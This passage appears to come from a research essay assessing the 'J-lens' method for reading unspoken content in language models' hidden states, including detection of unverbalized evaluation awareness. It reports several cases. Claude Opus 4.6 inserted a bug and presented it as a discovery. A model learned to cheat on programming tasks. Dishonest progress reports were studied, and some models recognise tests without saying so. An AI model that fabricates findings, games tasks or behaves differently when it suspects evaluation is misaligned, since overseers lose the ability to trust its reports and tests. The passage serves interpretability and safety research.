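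Overall, Nanda considers the J-lens good for generating hypotheses and less good for confirming them. The prompt injection is the clearest example, because Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation without the readout. Nanda expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misinterpreting its results, and would treat a suspicious token as a reason to investigate. If the J-lens showed signs that a model had recognised an evaluation without saying so, Nanda would raise the probability that it had by "a moderate amount".

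### Two ways to misread a token list

Choosing which tokens count as evidence after seeing the readout can produce false positives. Reading ten tokens at each of 14 layers for every position in a 1,000-token transcript gives 140,000 entries. If words such as "fake", "secret" and "trick" made up one in 10,000 entries for reasons unrelated to deceit, a reader would still find about 14 of them, and each could look striking next to the right sentence.

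In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. This may well reflect something real, but we can't tell from one example how often "panic" appears at commas where nothing is wrong.

Choosing the words in advance and counting them on neutral prompts gives a better idea of what a model holds but does not say. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At four stages of its training, they counted a fixed set of words, including "fake", "fraud" and "secretly", at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. The words almost never appeared before any of the special training, were common after the model had learned to cheat, and were less common after safety training.

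But the words were already common at the intermediate stage, when the model had only read synthetic documents about cheating and hadn't yet practised it. The researchers interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent, which fits their early appearance only if the documents had already given the model that intention. A simpler explanation, that coding requests triggered associations with the documents, fits equally well. Using a fixed word list prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

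A comparison prompt should therefore differ as little as possible from the suspicious one. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and started its reply with the option it normally rejected. They compared this with replies that started with the preferred option, a choice that made no sense for the person described, or a factual error such as the wrong capital city. "BUT" was much stronger after the rejected option than in any comparison. Words such as "false" and "although" also appeared after the factual errors and senseless choices, so they can't be specific to the model's own preferences.

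The model corrected the factual errors and senseless choices, or ended its turn, nearly every time. But when it had been made to choose an option it didn't prefer, it argued for that option in 88% of cases. The "BUT" was therefore an objection that rarely appeared in the output, whereas the model usually stated its disagreement with a factual error. This experiment comes closer than the other audits to reading a judgement about a statement, although "false" still doesn't identify which statement the model rejects.

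A comparison can also leave more than one explanation open. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the readout in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before its assistant training. It never appeared when they told either model to think about the same thing. The word could mean that the model had noticed its failure to suppress the thought, but the researchers call this interpretation speculative because the word could also be a response to the prohibition itself. Comparing successful and failed attempts at suppression would be more informative, but the model almost never succeeded with these prompts.

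Interventions also need their own comparisons. In one of the better examples, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on its progress. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more common in its J-lens readouts.

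Removing the directions for 176 such words erased most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. In a second test, using 100 role-plays with deceptive instructions, the removal made both models more deceptive. The trained model rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of this effect may not be specific to the training. These experiments address the third sense of belief, but they found the model using a set of ethical concepts, not a claim about the world.

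The opposite mistake is to assume that a word missing from the list is also missing from the hidden state. An automated auditor made this inference in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The auditor had to judge whether the model already represented the user as Russian before the first cue, the word "vodka". It found no Russian-related tokens in the early J-lens readouts and concluded that there were "no Russian-specific representations" there. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder had indicated the opposite. The autoencoder could be wrong, but the missing tokens weren't enough to show that, since the same lens had shown no number tokens while Sonnet 4.5 was tracking line lengths.

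Gurnee and colleagues warn that the J-lens could miss meanings that single tokens can't express, and that a model could carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without using the J-space. At some positions the top tokens made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause was noise, a concept without a name or their own failure to understand. They consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts for review, but don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every dangerous plan.

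### How many false alarms to expect

Gurnee and colleagues used a single score from the readout to measure suspicion of a test more systematically. They subtracted the average log-probability of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". The score rose when they steered a model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. It also fell on all eleven sets of test prompts they rewrote to look like real use, but the drop was statistically clear on only eight.

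The score was worse at separating tests from real use. Only 10 of the 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude. The model may not have recognised the other six as tests, or it may have recognised them without raising the scores of these two words.

They also compared the J-lens score with the verdicts of a natural language autoencoder at about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On a sample that included all 198, the score distinguished flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

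When flagged positions are this rare, even a fairly high AUROC leaves many false alarms. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width and the sample is representative, a cut-off that caught half of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 6,500 unflagged ones, or roughly 65 for each correct catch. A catch counts as correct only because it agrees with another method of reading the same hidden states, and nobody can check that method's results directly.

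### A model that notices tests without saying so

A better test needs a record of when the model recognised an evaluation, but the model's written reasoning is an increasingly unreliable record. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11%. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task.

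In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers when it believes someone is evaluating it. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they hold this belief. They then trained it further to remove most of the discussion of tests and of the symbol from its reasoning, while keeping the symbol in its answers. In the main experiments, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

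The symbol's frequency depended strongly on what the researchers told the model about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested. This suggests a disposition that holds across many subjects, which is the fourth sense of belief, although the evidence for it comes from outputs. The disposition has limits, since the symbol remained rare on tasks that used tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

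Without such a prompt, the model produced the symbol mostly on exam-like questions. The symbol appeared in nearly every answer to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but in no more than 20% of answers on any safety test. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen's output had described the question as looking like a test item, but not on those where the output had raised the possibility that someone was probing Qwen's behaviour.

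Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the hidden states before it appeared. They built all the readers on the original Qwen, so that none could have learned what the symbol meant. For the J-lens, they used groups of words associated with evaluation, with real use, or with neither, and added up the probability that the lens gave to each group. Different combinations of these sums produced 22 readouts. They averaged each one over a range of layers fixed in advance from the results of Gurnee and colleagues. The readers did best at a position just before the model started its reasoning, with these AUROCs:

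| Test set | J-lens, best word groups | J-lens, Anthropic's readout | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

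The best J-lens readout used longer word lists and subtracted the total for real-use words from the total for evaluation words. It had the highest median of any method, but did no better than guessing on Triggers, a set of prompts for testing evaluation awareness. Anthropic's readout was close to guessing on three of the four sets, far below the 0.853 that Gurnee and colleagues reported for their score on Opus 4.6. The two figures come from different models and labels, so the score may still work on Claude, but the drop shows that agreement between two internal readers doesn't guarantee that either can predict behaviour.

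Even the median of 0.717 is probably inflated. The researchers fixed the word groups without using the labels, but they took the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions. BBH also contains a shortcut, since the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol by itself with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the best J-lens readout, 0.562 for the activation oracle and 0.527 for the probe.

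Despite these weak scores, the hidden states computed from the prompt must, taken together, contain enough information to predict the symbol fairly well. When Donnelly and colleagues ran the same prompt several times, the symbol appeared at consistent rates, so the prompt largely determined the outcome. The information may have been spread over several positions, or in a form that neither the word groups nor the other readers could detect.
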